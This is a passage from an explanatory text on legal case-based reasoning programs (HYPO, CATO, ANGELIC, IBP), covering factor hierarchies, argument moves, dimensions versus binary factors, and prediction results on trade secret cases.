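The factor hierarchy is a graph that connects the 26 factors at the bottom to more general conclusions, called abstract factors, above them. The abstract factors in the middle are what Aleven called intermediate legal concerns, such as whether the plaintiff made efforts to keep the information secret, or whether the defendant had notice that it was confidential. Those at the top are legal issues, such as whether the information was a trade secret. Bench-Capon counts five issues, each with its own hierarchy beneath it, though some factors belong to more than one.

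An upward link means that the lower factor is evidence for or against the higher one. Security measures (F6) are evidence that the plaintiff made efforts to maintain secrecy, and a waiver of confidentiality (F23) is evidence that she did not. Because the links represent evidence rather than classification, a factor can link to more than one higher factor. A nondisclosure agreement (F4), for example, supports conclusions about both the plaintiff's efforts at secrecy and the relationship between the parties.

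According to Roth, Aleven left the final conclusion about whether the defendant is liable out of the hierarchy because CATO used the hierarchy to interpret differences between cases, not to decide the cases.

Each link is either strong or weak. In a fragment that Roth reproduces, security measures weakly support the conclusion that the plaintiff made efforts at secrecy, while a waiver of confidentiality strongly opposes it. When both are present, the waiver blocks the support from the security measures, and CATO does not draw the conclusion. This seems sensible, since posting a guard means little if the plaintiff has signed away her right to confidentiality.

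Zhang and colleagues spell out the rule in a version of CATO's method that they use to test language models. A path from a factor up to a conclusion is strong if every link in it is strong, and weak otherwise. An opposing factor in the same case can block a weak path if its own path to the same conclusion is strong, but nothing can block a strong path.

This rule resolves only some of the conflicts. Bench-Capon gives the example of a defendant who deceived the plaintiff (F26) and also reverse engineered the product (F25). He doubts that there is a general answer to whether this defendant used questionable means, because it may depend on the facts of the case, which CATO cannot access.

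### Explaining a difference away

To downplay a distinction is to argue that it does not matter, given what the factor is evidence for. Wyner and colleagues divide downplaying into substitution and cancellation, and illustrate both with two real cases.

In *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery*, Mason claimed that the distillery had taken his recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade. Two factors favored the distillery: Mason had disclosed the recipe in negotiations (F1), and others could work it out (F16). Three favored Mason: he had taken security measures (F6), nobody else made the drink (F15), and the distillery knew that the recipe was confidential (F21). Wyner and colleagues treat the case as undecided and argue for Mason from *Bryce v. Gladstone*, which the plaintiff had won. *Bryce* shares F1, F6 and F21 with *Mason*, and also has a nondisclosure agreement (F4) and identical products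 (F18). The distillery can distinguish *Bryce* on F4 and F18, which *Mason* lacks, and on F16, which *Bryce* lacks.

Mason can answer the point about F4 by substitution. He had no nondisclosure agreement, but his security measures stand in for one because both are evidence of efforts at secrecy. He can answer F16 by cancellation. Others could work out the recipe, which suggests that it was available outside his business, but nobody else made the drink, which suggests that it was not.

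F18 is harder to counter. Identical products suggest that the defendant used the plaintiff's information, and none of the factors in *Mason* bears on whether the defendant did.

Substitution compares the two cases, whereas cancellation takes place inside one of them. Either can work on both types of distinction:

- If a plaintiff's factor is missing from the current case, another plaintiff's factor there may support the same conclusion. Alternatively, a defendant's factor in the precedent may cancel the missing factor, so that the earlier plaintiff was no better off.
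- If the current case has an additional defendant's factor, the precedent may contain another defendant's factor that supports the same conclusion, so that the earlier court faced the same kind of problem. Alternatively, a plaintiff's factor in the current case may cancel the new one.

The substitution in *Mason* shows a weakness in the method. The plaintiff in *Bryce* had both a nondisclosure agreement (F4) and security measures (F6), while Mason had only security measures. The rule allows F6 to stand in for F4 even though F6 was already on the list of similarities. The distillery's lawyer could object that F6 shows only that both plaintiffs made some effort to protect their secrets, not that they made equal efforts.

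Emphasising a distinction is the opposite move, in which the opponent argues that it reflects a deeper contrast between the cases. In Roth's example, the plaintiff in the precedent had taken security measures and the current plaintiff had not. The defendant can argue that the current plaintiff made no effort at all to maintain secrecy, which sounds much worse than failing to take a particular security measure. The contrast becomes sharper if the earlier plaintiff also had a nondisclosure agreement or if the current plaintiff waived confidentiality.

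### How abstract should the comparison be?

Factors become too easy to substitute for each other at high enough levels of the hierarchy. A unique product and locked doors are largely unrelated, but both help to show that there was a trade secret, so either could replace the other at that level. The same problem arose with the snail in the ginger beer.

CATO had rules of thumb for choosing. Roth sets them out from Aleven's dissertation:

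- The abstract factor on which an argument relies must have a direct link to factors at the bottom level. This excludes most of the legal issues, because a parallel as broad as "both cases involved a trade secret" convinces nobody.
- The evidence for that abstract factor must not be blocked.
- When CATO emphasises a distinction, the contrast must also hold at the levels above, apart from the legal issues. Otherwise the opponent could answer by pointing to a parallel higher up.

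If several abstract factors passed these tests, CATO moved to a more general one only when this brought more of the two cases' factors into the argument. It also preferred short arguments and avoided repetition. *Reasoning Symbolically About Partially Matched Cases* (Ashley and Aleven, 1997) describes the program as fitting its interpretation of a difference to the two cases being compared. The same factor could therefore be evidence of secrecy in one argument and of a confidential relationship in another.

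These rules are about persuasion, and Aleven did not claim that they determine which level of generality is legally correct. In a 2021 paper, Bench-Capon broadly agrees with them, stating that a reply is more persuasive the closer the two factors are to their common ancestor.

### The eight argument moves

Aleven described the arguments that CATO could make as eight moves:

1. draw an analogy to a past case with a favourable outcome;
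2. distinguish a past case with an unfavourable outcome;
3. downplay a distinction (new in CATO);
4. emphasise a distinction (new in CATO);
5. cite a favourable case to emphasise strengths;
6. cite a favourable case to argue that weaknesses are not fatal;
7. answer the opponent's case with a more on-point counterexample;
8. answer the opponent's case with an equally on-point counterexample.

The two new moves depend on the factor hierarchy. HYPO had earlier versions of the others. For instance, it cited *Data General* to argue that Crown's disclosures did not defeat the claim. CATO also introduced the use of the hierarchy to organise an argument. It could group points from several cases under the legal issues they concerned, whereas HYPO printed its arguments one precedent at a time.

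### A worked example

Suppose a company sues a competitor over the design of an industrial valve. The company had shown its design to outsiders (F10), but they were obliged to keep it confidential (F12). The competitor knew the design was confidential (F21). However, anyone who buys the valve can take it apart and work out the design (F16), which weakens the company's claim.

The company's lawyer finds a precedent that the plaintiff won. That plaintiff had also disclosed its information to outsiders (F10). It had taken security measures (F6), and the defendant had signed a nondisclosure agreement (F4).

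- Current case: F10 (d), F12 (p), F16 (d), F21 (p)
- Precedent, won by the plaintiff: F4 (p), F6 (p), F10 (d)

The only factor the two cases share is F10, which favours the defendant. The company can cite the precedent to argue that an earlier plaintiff told outsiders and still won, but the analogy is weak. In the scheme that Wyner and colleagues use, the plaintiff claims that the shared plaintiff's factors outweighed the shared defendant's factors in the precedent. Here the cases share no plaintiff's factors, so the company would be claiming that nothing outweighed the disclosures. The earlier plaintiff presumably won because of F4 and F6, and the company needs to show that it has something comparable.

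The competitor can distinguish the precedent by pointing to F4 and F6, which are plaintiff's factors found only in the precedent, and to F16, a defendant's factor found only in the current case. F12 and F21 are also differences, but they strengthen the company's position, so the competitor cannot use them.

The next table groups the factors under the relevant abstract factors. The links follow Aleven's hierarchy, as reported by Bench-Capon and by Wyner and colleagues, but the table omits some intermediate layers.

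| Question in the hierarchy | Precedent | Current case |
|---|---|---|
| Did the plaintiff make efforts to maintain secrecy? | F4 (p), F6 (p), F10 (d) | F12 (p), F10 (d) |
| Did the defendant have notice of confidentiality? | F4 (p) | F21 (p) |
| Was there an express confidentiality agreement? | F4 (p) | – |
| Was the information known or available outside the business? | – | F16 (d) |

The company can use F12 to downplay the distinction over security measures (F6). It took no recorded security measures, but it did restrict what outsiders could do with the design, which is also an effort to maintain secrecy. F12 is absent from the precedent, so this is a real exchange of one protection for another, unlike the substitution in *Mason*.

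The reply fails if F10 blocks F12, which would require F12 to have a weak path to the conclusion about secrecy and F10 a strong one. Setting up the links that way would be odd, because F12 describes a restriction on the same disclosures that F10 records. The company also has a weaker reply by cancellation. The earlier plaintiff had told outsiders too, so its efforts at secrecy were imperfect.

**The nondisclosure agreement (F4).** F21 can stand in for F4 as evidence of notice, because a defendant who simply knows that the information is confidential has the same notice as one who signs a nondisclosure agreement. Insofar as F4 mattered as evidence of efforts at secrecy, F12 can again stand in for it.

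But the competitor can emphasise F4 by using another part of the hierarchy. F4 also showed that the parties had an express confidentiality agreement, and nothing in the current case supports that conclusion. The competitor knew the design was confidential but never promised to keep it confidential. One side can downplay F4 and the other can emphasise it because F4 is evidence for more than one conclusion. Zhang and colleagues call a distinction significant only if one side can emphasise it and the other cannot downplay it, so F4 is not significant by their definition.

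**Reverse engineering (F16).** For a substitution, the company would need a factor in the precedent that favors the defendant and supports the same conclusion as F16, and the only candidate is F10. The company could argue that outsiders had some way to learn the information in both cases, but this parallel is much looser than the ones above. F10 is evidence about how the plaintiff treated its secret, while F16 is evidence about what anyone could learn from the product. They support the same conclusion only at a more general level, such as whether there was a trade secret, and CATO generally avoided parallels that broad. Another objection is that the current case also contains F10, so this company has both weaknesses, while the earlier plaintiff had only F10.

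For a cancellation, the company would need a factor in its own case that favors the plaintiff and counts against the information being available. Mason could use F15, because nobody else made his drink. This company has F12 (a promise by outsiders) and F21 (the competitor's knowledge), but neither makes the valve harder to take apart.

So nothing in the two cases offsets F16, and the competitor can emphasise it. Any customer in the current case could learn the secret from the product itself, which nobody could do in the precedent, as far as its factors show.

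The company can still cite a third case, Mason's, to argue that F16 does not always defeat a claim, because Mason won although others could work out his recipe. The competitor will answer that Mason had security measures and a unique product, and that he had not disclosed the recipe to outsiders. CATO could set out this exchange, but it did not choose a winner.

### Did it help students?

Aleven and Ashley (1995), in *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain*, report an early trial with 17 beginning law students. Some used CATO with a human tutor's guidance, while the others had more traditional classroom teaching that did not use CATO's model. The instruction with CATO was as good as the classroom teaching, but no better. The trial was a formative evaluation, meant mainly to guide the program's development, and with so few students it could have missed a modest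 difference in either direction.

In a fuller test, reported in *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills* (Aleven and Ashley, 1997), selected first-year students at the University of Pittsburgh's law school used CATO for three weeks of their second-semester legal writing course. A comparison group studied in small groups with a highly experienced instructor. The CATO students' basic argument skills improved by a statistically significant amount, comparable to the other group's improvement, but they were less well prepared than that group to write a legal memo.

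CATO matched an experienced teacher working with small groups, which is a good result because few law students get that kind of attention. The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the factor hierarchy, because the students used all of CATO, including its database, examples and exercises.

Aleven and Ashley also had the program's own answers graded blind. CATO scored among the best in the class on argument skills but below average on the memo. The first result is not too surprising, because the test covered the kind of argument CATO was built to produce. The memo result is more informative because the students who learned from CATO also fell short on that task, which suggests that writing a good memo takes something the eight moves leave out.

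### What could a user check and dispute?

Bench-Capon's 2021 paper includes a short argument in CATO's style, adapted from one about *Mason* in Aleven's dissertation. The argument begins with the claim that the plaintiff should win, then covers the legal issues one by one. Under each issue, it lists the factors that support the plaintiff and responds to those that do not. For example, one response is that although the plaintiff disclosed information to outsiders, this does not rule out a trade secret, especially where the plaintiff took security measures. The argument cites a case for this point.

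A reader can check an argument like this one piece at a time. She can ask whether the plaintiff's precautions in the current case amount to security measures, or read the cited case to see whether it has the factors that the argument relies on. She can also look for a counterexample, or accept all the factors and object to the interpretation, as the competitor did with the nondisclosure agreement. The grouping by issue helps her decide what to check. If the defendant admits using improper means, for example, she no longer needs to check whether he used bribery or deception.

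Roth notes that CATO treated the links in its hierarchy as background knowledge, "grounded in the common sense of the legal claim", and had no way to argue for or against them. A student could see that F21 supported the conclusion about notice, but could not ask the program to defend that link or consider an argument against it. Aleven and Ashley's 1997 paper does not explain how they drew up the hierarchy.

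Bench-Capon later did something like this. In *Mason*, the distillery argued that the recipe could not be a trade secret because others could easily duplicate it. The court replied that this evidence had to be weighed alongside the evidence in favour of a trade secret, and it did not mention that the drink was unique. Bench-Capon concludes that security measures (F6) should be able to count against F16, and he places F6 under the question of whether the information was valuable as well as the question of secrecy.

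The change would not help the valve company, because its case lacks F6. But if security measures can count against reverse engineering, the company's lawyer could argue that restrictions on outsiders (F12) should count too. If they did, she could respond to the only distinction she had been unable to answer.

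## What is lost when a matter of degree becomes a yes-or-no factor?

The valve company could not rebut the point that any buyer could take its product apart and work out the design (factor F16). F16 applies to a valve that a mechanic could copy in an afternoon, and it might also apply to one that a team of engineers would need three years to copy, though a judge would probably care about the difference. HYPO had no dimension for reverse engineering, but it recorded some other facts by degree, which CATO never did.

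### How factors map onto dimensions

Bench-Capon places 14 of CATO's 26 factors on HYPO's dimensions. Each of the 14 covers a point or a range of points on a dimension. Whoever defines the factor decides in advance which side it favours, and it then favours that side in every case within the range. CATO records whether a case falls within the range but discards the case's position on the dimension.

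| HYPO's dimension | Position on it | CATO's factor |
|---|---|---|
| Security measures adopted | Defendant's end (minimal measures) | F19, no security measures (d) |
| Security measures adopted | Any other point | F6, security measures (p) |
| Secrets voluntarily disclosed | Plaintiff's end (no outsiders told) | None |
| Secrets voluntarily disclosed | Any other point | F10, disclosed to outsiders (d) |
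| Secrets voluntarily disclosed | Towards the defendant's end | F27, disclosed in a public forum (d) |

CATO's factors don't quite match HYPO's dimensions. The lowest point on HYPO's security dimension was minimal measures, while F19 means the plaintiff took none. F27 depends on where the plaintiff revealed the information, not on how many people heard it.

CATO would record the same factor, F10, for disclosure to Crown's handful of outsiders, the 100 in *Midland-Ross* and the 6,000 in *Data General*, so Crown could no longer distinguish *Midland-Ross* by degree. USM also could not argue that it took more precautions than the plaintiff in *Healy* if the analyst gave both plaintiffs F6. Bench-Capon's *Some Observations on Modelling Case Based Reasoning With Formal Argument Models* (1999) quotes Aleven's statement that CATO could not compare cases by the magnitude of their factors because it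 did not store the magnitudes.

The word "factor" makes the change easy to miss. According to Bench-Capon's summary of a 2002 clarification by Rissland and Ashley, Rissland's group in Massachusetts and researchers in Pittsburgh both came to prefer "factor" to "dimension" because it sounded more legal. But Rissland's group used it as a new name for HYPO's dimensions, while the Pittsburgh researchers used it for CATO's yes-or-no features.

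The *Restatement* also uses the word "factors", but for matters of degree. It tells courts to consider "the extent" to which outsiders know the information, "the amount of effort or money" spent developing it, and "the ease or difficulty" of properly acquiring or duplicating it. Bench-Capon observes that each of the six considerations seems to require an estimate of degree. An analyst who replaces them with yes-or-no factors has to decide which side a fact favours, whether a factor applies to the case, and how strongly it counts. Neither party can then dispute those decisions within the program.

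### Which side does a fact favour?

In *Pierson v. Post*, a New York case of 1805, Post was chasing a fox with horse and hounds and had cornered it when Pierson killed it. Post sued and lost because he had never possessed the fox. Both sides accepted that the case depended on how close Post had come to seizing the animal, but they disagreed about how close he had to come.

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues, in *Argumentation Schemes for Reasoning about Factors with Dimensions* (2013), set out the progress of a hunt as a dimension with seven points:

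```
none < seen < chase started < hot pursuit < wounded < capture inevitable < possessed
```

An earlier analysis described the case with two factors: the fox was not caught, and the hunt took place on open land. Both favour Pierson. Once the analyst has written "not caught", Post has lost, and the program cannot express his argument that a fox in that situation should count as caught.

Legal authorities have drawn the line between "caught" and "not caught" at different places on the same scale. Judge Livingston, who dissented, thought hot pursuit was enough. The Roman law of Justinian required actual possession. Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist, seems to have accepted wounding, though some readers think he required inevitable capture.

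Atkinson and colleagues therefore require a party to argue that a factor applies. The party cites a source for applying the factor at some point on the scale, and shows that the current case lies at that point or further in the same direction. The source can be a precedent, a legal commentary, a definition or the party's own contention. The opponent can attack the source, as Livingston did when he objected that Justinian was too old. An opponent can also object that a precedent comes from a lower court or another jurisdiction.

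Courts can then apply *Pierson* to later disputes. If hot pursuit does not amount to catching a fox, neither does starting a chase or seeing the animal. Possession does, by the ordinary meaning of the word. The result alone does not settle a case in which the hunter has wounded the fox or is certain to catch it, so both sides can still argue it.

Atkinson and colleagues' method starts the argument closer to the facts, but not from the facts alone. The analyst still has to judge where each hunt belongs on the scale, and a hunter could dispute whether capture was inevitable.

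This loss matters less in trade secret law than in fox-hunting cases. As Bench-Capon notes, any competitive advantage favours the plaintiff, however weakly, so little is lost by fixing in advance which side it favours. A period spent abroad can favour either side, depending on its length. In a dispute about whether someone has moved his fiscal domicile, roughly the country to which he belongs for tax purposes, a long absence supports the claim that he moved and a short one counts against it.

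### When does a factor apply?

Everyone agrees that F16 ("reverse engineerable") favours the defendant, but it is harder to say when a product has it. Bench-Capon points out that the term could mean that someone could build a copy after a quick look, or that experts could do it with many years of work. Arguably anything can be reverse engineered with enough effort and ingenuity, so a factor that covers every product someone could conceivably copy would apply to nearly all of them and would not help to distinguish cases. To limit the factor to products that are easy to copy, the analyst has to decide how easy copying must be.

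Suppose the valve would take three years to copy. The company's lawyer wants to concede that a competitor could work out the design, but argue that the difficulty of doing so is a reason to protect it. In CATO she can only accept F16 or persuade the analyst to remove it. If she accepts it, F16 counts for the competitor just as it would if the design were obvious from the outside. Removing it would deny him an argument he is entitled to make.

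A yes-or-no feature is harmless where the law sets the threshold. Age is a matter of degree, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon note in *The Roles of Dimensions and Values in Legal CBR* (case-based reasoning) that if the law only distinguishes adults from minors, every age above 18 has the same legal effect. They add that even such a threshold can move, since the British age of majority was 21 before 1970. In Bench-Capon's examples from 1999, the British rules on "ordinary residence" required three years, while the age for a state pension depended on whether the claimant was a man or a woman. A programmer can write down either rule. But where no statute gives a number, courts have to find the threshold case by case, and the parties may disagree only about where it lies. HYPO's boundary counterexamples were useful for locating it.

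Some uncertainty should also end in a yes or no, such as a court's doubt about whether the defendant bribed an employee. Bench-Capon argues that the court should resolve this doubt by applying the standard of proof. If the evidence meets the standard, the court treats the bribe as established and does not give it less weight because the evidence was close. How much a bribe helps the plaintiff is a separate matter. A program that used one number for both the certainty of the bribe and its weight might wrongly treat a barely proven bribe as a minor one.

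### How strongly does it count?

A court may have to weigh one matter of degree against another. In the tax example, both the length of the person's absence and the share of his income that he earns abroad matter. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest that a larger share might make up for a shorter absence. On a graph of absence against income share, the line between "moved" and "did not move" would then slope.

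Yes-or-no factors cannot reproduce a trade-off in which more of one quantity makes up for less of another. Suppose one factor means an absence of more than two years and another means that more than half of a person's income comes from abroad. Someone who has been away for 25 months and earns 5 percent abroad has only the first factor. So does someone who has been away for ten years and earns 45 percent abroad. A program given only these factors must treat the two alike, although the second has a far better claim to have moved. More factors with narrower ranges would help, but the analyst would have to choose each new boundary in advance.

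CATO's strong and weak links do not solve this problem, because a link has the same strength in every case. If six locks and one lock both count as F6, they equally support the conclusion that the plaintiff made efforts to maintain secrecy.

### Why did researchers keep using factors?

Bench-Capon calls CATO's factors a sensible simplification for teaching students to distinguish cases. Students can compare two cases' lists of factors at a glance, and how the factors got onto the lists does not matter for that exercise. The simplification also discarded little detail, since most of HYPO's dimensions had no more than two values.

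Factors also made the logic of precedent much easier to write down. Bench-Capon credits the method that later researchers built on to Henry Prakken and Giovanni Sartor, who published it in 1998. They turn a precedent into three rules. Take the precedent in the valve example, which the plaintiff won with F4 and F6 on her side and F10 against her:

1. F4 and F6 together are a reason to decide for the plaintiff.
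2. F10 is a reason to decide for the defendant.
3. The first reason outweighs the second.

If we also assume that another factor for one side always makes that side's case stronger, the precedent settles every case in which the plaintiff has at least F4 and F6 and the defendant has no factor other than F10. This result doesn't require anyone to say how much any factor weighs. With 13 factors a side, 2,048 sets of plaintiff's factors contain F4 and F6, and the defendant can have F10 or nothing, so a single precedent settles 4,096 combinations, though some would never occur in practice. That is a tiny part of the roughly 67 million possible combinations, so most cases remain open to argument.

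The assumption fails for matters of degree. Bench-Capon compares two people who claim to have moved abroad. One has two yes-or-no factors in his favour and has been away for 12 months. The other has only one of those factors but has been away for 20 months. Without a precedent, nobody can say which claim is stronger, because the extra factor might or might not make up for eight fewer months abroad. The assumption still holds between people who have been away for equally long, but each side's reasons no longer have a simple ordering. Prakken and Sartor had written that they saw no theoretical objection to extending their analysis to degrees. Bench-Capon considered this failure a theoretical difficulty, and he seems to be right.

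Two years later, he and Rissland argued for a return to dimensions anyway because, as *Pierson v. Post* illustrates, a case may depend on which factor covers its position on a dimension. If the analyst chooses the factor beforehand, the program leaves out the argument over that choice, which is the most important one in such a case. This is consistent with defending factors for teaching, since a simplification that suits a classroom exercise may be wrong for a program meant to represent the whole dispute.

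Formal theories of precedent now also cover dimensions, but scholars disagree about how much a past decision settles. Atkinson and Bench-Capon discuss an example in which a court finds that someone who was away for 36 months had moved abroad, because the absence was longer than a year. John Horty's theory would let a later court decide that 18 months is too short, but Adam Rigoni objects that this contradicts the first court's reason.

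### The ANGELIC experiments

A group at the University of Liverpool tested whether treating factors as matters of degree would help a program predict who wins a case. Their ANGELIC method represents an area of law as a tree, with factors at the bottom, legal issues near the top and a rule at each branching point for combining what lies below. *A Methodology for Designing Systems to Reason with Legal Cases* (2016) describes an earlier version built on CATO's hierarchy, with yes-or-no factors. In *ANGELIC Secrets* (2016), Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon replaced the yes-or-no factors with scores.

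The three researchers arranged CATO's factors on seven new dimensions: agreements between the parties, dubious methods, legitimate practical means, security measures, the value of the information, disclosure by the plaintiff, and availability from other sources. Each dimension ran from 10, best for the plaintiff, to 0, best for the defendant. For dubious methods, invasive techniques scored 10, bribery 9 and deception 8. For disclosure, telling outsiders under a duty of confidentiality scored 8, telling them without one scored 1, and disclosing the information in a public forum scored 0. They chose the scores based on their own view of how strongly each factor counts.

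The program worked up the tree from these scores:

- For each dimension, it took the case's best score for the plaintiff and its best score for the defendant. If the case had no relevant factor, it used a default, which favoured the plaintiff except on dubious methods, where she had to show misconduct.
- If both sides had a score on one dimension, it chose between them. A waiver of confidentiality, for instance, overrode a nondisclosure agreement.
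- If two dimensions pointed in different directions, it followed the researchers' view of which legal purpose mattered more.
- At the level of the issues, it compared each result with a threshold and combined the answers to find a winner.

Bench-Capon describes the reasoning as fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value from 0 to 1. In the usual version, "A and B" takes the lower of the two values and "A or B" takes the higher.

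The test used 32 trade secret cases, the only ones from a larger collection whose factors were publicly available. The yes-or-no program had decided 25 correctly. The program with scores decided 29 correctly, and 31 after its designers changed the descriptions of two cases.

| Program | Correct, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no factors, following CATO's hierarchy | 25 |
| Scores on seven dimensions | 29 |
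| Scores, after changes to two case descriptions | 31 |

The fair comparison is between 25 and 29 correct outcomes, because both programs started from the same descriptions of the cases. Using scores corrected five of the yes-or-no program's seven errors and introduced one new error. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues attribute the improvement to better handling of F16, which had caused trouble before. This is encouraging because F16 seems to be the factor most in need of degrees. But the two programs gave different outcomes in only six cases. If each had been equally likely to be right in those cases, a split of five to one or wider, in either direction, would happen by chance about 22 percent of the time. The researchers had also worked with the same 32 cases before, so the test gives little evidence of how well the scores would work on new ones.

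The increase from 29 to 31 came from correcting the descriptions of two cases, so it is not evidence for using degrees. The description of *Goldberg* included disclosure in a public forum. The researchers removed it because the court had held that the defendant could not escape its duty of confidence by pointing to lawful sources it had never used. The description of *Space Aero*, the precedent that HYPO cited for USM, included F19 (no security measures), although the judges had found the plaintiff's precautions "reasonably sufficient" under the circumstances. The researchers replaced F19 with the default and added F21 (the defendant knew the information was confidential). A refined version of ANGELIC in the same table of results, apparently an improved version of the yes-or-no program, also scored 31.

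The remaining error was in a case about the Church of Scientology. Its factors strongly favoured the plaintiff, but the plaintiff lost. According to a newspaper report that Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues quote, the appeal judges held that state law protected economic secrets but not religious ones. No score on any of the seven dimensions could have captured that distinction.

The experiment also did little to solve the valve company's problem. It assigned scores to factors and kept the old case descriptions, so every product with F16 received a 3, whether copying it would take an afternoon or three years. The program could treat reverse engineering as a moderate weakness instead of a decisive one, but not as a smaller weakness for one product than for another. An analyst could in principle give each product its own score but, as Bench-Capon acknowledges, the analyst would still assign it outside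 the program, where neither side could argue that a 3 should have been a 6.

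## How well do expert-coded factors predict what courts decide?

HYPO and CATO set out arguments for both sides and left the decision to the reader. In 2003, Brüninghaus and Ashley added a rule for choosing a winner in Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), a program that takes a case described by CATO's factors, predicts who will win and prints an explanation.

### Splitting the case into issues

IBP works on the five legal issues at the top of CATO's factor hierarchy and predicts a winner on each. CATO kept the issues separate, but IBP joins them in what its developers called a logical model, which Bench-Capon traces to the *Restatement*. The plaintiff has to show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it. It was a trade secret if it was valuable (V) and she made efforts to keep it secret (S). The defendant misappropriated it if he obtained it by improper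 means (M), or if he used it (U) in breach of a confidential relationship (C). The plaintiff therefore wins if

V and S and (M or (U and C)).

A plaintiff must win on both value and secrecy to win the case, however badly the defendant behaved, but can lose on improper means and still win through breach of confidence.

The next table follows Bench-Capon's list of the factors that bear on each issue. (His list gives no issue for F5 or F11, and IBP did not use F3.)

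| Issue | Factors for the plaintiff | Factors for the defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Value (V) | F8 competitive advantage, F15 unique product | F16 reverse engineerable, F20 known to competitors, F24 available elsewhere, F27 disclosed in a public forum |
| Secrecy (S) | F4 nondisclosure agreement, F6 security measures, F12 outsiders under restrictions | F10 disclosed to outsiders, F19 no security measures |
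| Confidential relationship (C) | F4 nondisclosure agreement, F13 noncompetition agreement, F21 knew it was confidential | F1 disclosed in negotiations, F23 waiver of confidentiality |
| Use (U) | F7 employee brought information, F8 competitive advantage, F14 restricted materials used, F18 identical products | F17 independently developed, F25 reverse engineered |
| Improper means (M) | F2 employee paid to switch, F7 employee brought information, F14 restricted materials used, F22 invasive techniques, F26 deception | F17 independently developed, F25 reverse engineered |

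Splitting cases by issue lets a small library of precedents cover more new cases. With about 67 million possible combinations of factors, a new case will seldom match a precedent exactly. An issue with six factors has only 64 combinations, and the five issues in the table have 320 between them. A precedent can help with one issue even if the rest of the dispute was different. Bench-Capon notes that CABARET, an earlier program by Rissland and David Skalak about tax deductions for home offices, also used rules to narrow the comparison of cases in this way.

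The disadvantage is that IBP cannot represent how one issue affects another. A judge might excuse weak security measures because the defendant lied to get the secret, but IBP would decide the secrecy issue using only the five factors in that issue's row.

### What happens when the factors conflict?

*Issue-Based Prediction Basics*, a guide to an open-source version of the program, sets out the procedure. For each of the five issues:

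1. If the case has no factor that bears on the issue, IBP uses a default. The default favours the plaintiff on every issue except improper means, which has none.
2. If all the relevant factors favour one side, IBP predicts that this side wins the issue.
3. If they conflict, IBP looks for precedents with the same factors on that issue. If one side won all of them, it predicts that side. If the results are mixed, it tries to explain away the defendants' wins. It predicts the plaintiff if it can explain away all of them, and the defendant if it cannot.
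4. If there are no such precedents, it drops the plaintiff's factors one at a time and searches again. It predicts the plaintiff only if these searches favour her. Otherwise it abstains, meaning that it gives no prediction for the issue.

The last step is a form of *a fortiori* reasoning. If a plaintiff with one fewer point in her favour would still win, this plaintiff should too.

*Computer Models for Legal Prediction* (Ashley and Bruninghaus, 2006) describes IBP as testing a hypothesis about who will win each issue. The program shows the user any counterexamples it finds and builds arguments from them, so a lawyer can disagree with how it explained away a counterexample.

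The third step tries to explain away only the defendants' wins because the library records each precedent's factors and overall winner, but not who won each issue. Under the logical model, a plaintiff who won must have succeeded on both value and secrecy. A defendant could have won on either, or because he had not misappropriated anything, so his win may be irrelevant to the issue IBP is testing.

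### Knock-out and weak factors

IBP uses knock-out factors to explain away precedents. Suppose it is testing the secrecy issue and finds a case that the defendant won, but in which the plaintiff had disclosed her secret in a public forum. Public disclosure is a knock-out factor and probably accounts for the result, so IBP can set the precedent aside if the current plaintiff made no such disclosure.

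The definition, which Bench-Capon quotes, has two parts. A knock-out factor represents "behavior paradigmatically proscribed or encouraged under trade secret law", and the side it favours must be at least 80 percent more likely to win when it is present than in cases generally. If plaintiffs win half of all cases, then plaintiffs with the factor must win at least 90 percent of theirs. (Taken literally, no factor could be a knock-out for a side that already wins more than about 56 percent of cases, because its chance of winning would have to exceed 100 percent.)

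IBP's knock-out factors for the plaintiff include competitive advantage (F8) and deception (F26). Those for the defendant include independent development (F17), no security measures (F19), information known to competitors (F20) and disclosure in a public forum (F27). The demonstration version in the open-source guide has only F19 and F27.

A weak factor makes a win less than 20 percent more likely than in cases generally, so it would raise a 50 percent chance to less than 60 percent. Disclosure in negotiations (F1) and reverse engineerability (F16) are weak factors. IBP lets weak factors support other factors, but if an issue has only weak factors, it treats the issue as not raised.

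This adds back some of the information about strength that CATO's yes-or-no factors leave out, but each factor still has the same strength in every case.

### The valve company again

The valve company's case has four factors: disclosure to outsiders (F10), restrictions on those outsiders (F12), a design that could be reverse engineered (F16) and the competitor's knowledge that the design was confidential (F21).

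F16 is the only factor relevant to the issue of value. Because F16 is weak, IBP does not treat the issue as raised and decides it for the company by default.

On secrecy, F10 and F12 conflict, so IBP looks for precedents with both. Suppose the library has two: *Data General*, which the plaintiff won, and an invented case in which the plaintiff also revealed the secret in a public forum (F27) and lost. The valve company made no public disclosure, so IBP can explain away the invented case and predict that the company wins this issue as well.

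Because of F21, the company wins on the issue of a confidential relationship. No factor bears on whether the competitor used the information, so the company wins that issue by default. It has now won on value, secrecy, relationship and use, which is enough without showing improper means, so IBP predicts that it wins the case.

That prediction depends on IBP's rule about weak factors, which excludes F16. Without the rule, IBP would have decided the value issue, and therefore the whole case, for the competitor. F16 was also the one distinction the company could not answer when arguing in CATO's style. IBP does not provide an answer either. It disregards F16 because the factor had little effect on who won past cases, which is a reasonable basis for a prediction but not an argument the company's lawyer could make in court.

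### Results on 186 cases

Ashley and Brüninghaus tested IBP on CATO's 148 cases and several dozen more, using a leave-one-out test, which predicts each case's outcome from all the others. They compared IBP with predictors based on HYPO's and CATO's criteria for relevant precedents, and with standard machine learning methods such as Naive Bayes. Naive Bayes estimates how often each factor occurs in each side's wins and combines these figures as if the factors were independent.

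The counts below are from Bench-Capon's table of results. The percentages follow from the counts, apart from CATO's, which are the ones he prints.

| Program | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of all cases | Right, of cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HYPO | 127 | 9 | 50 | 68.3% | 93.4% |
| CATO | 152 | 19 | 22 | 77.8% | 88.8% |
| Naive Bayes | 161 | 25 | 0 | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| IBP | 170 | 15 | 1 | 91.4% | 91.9% |

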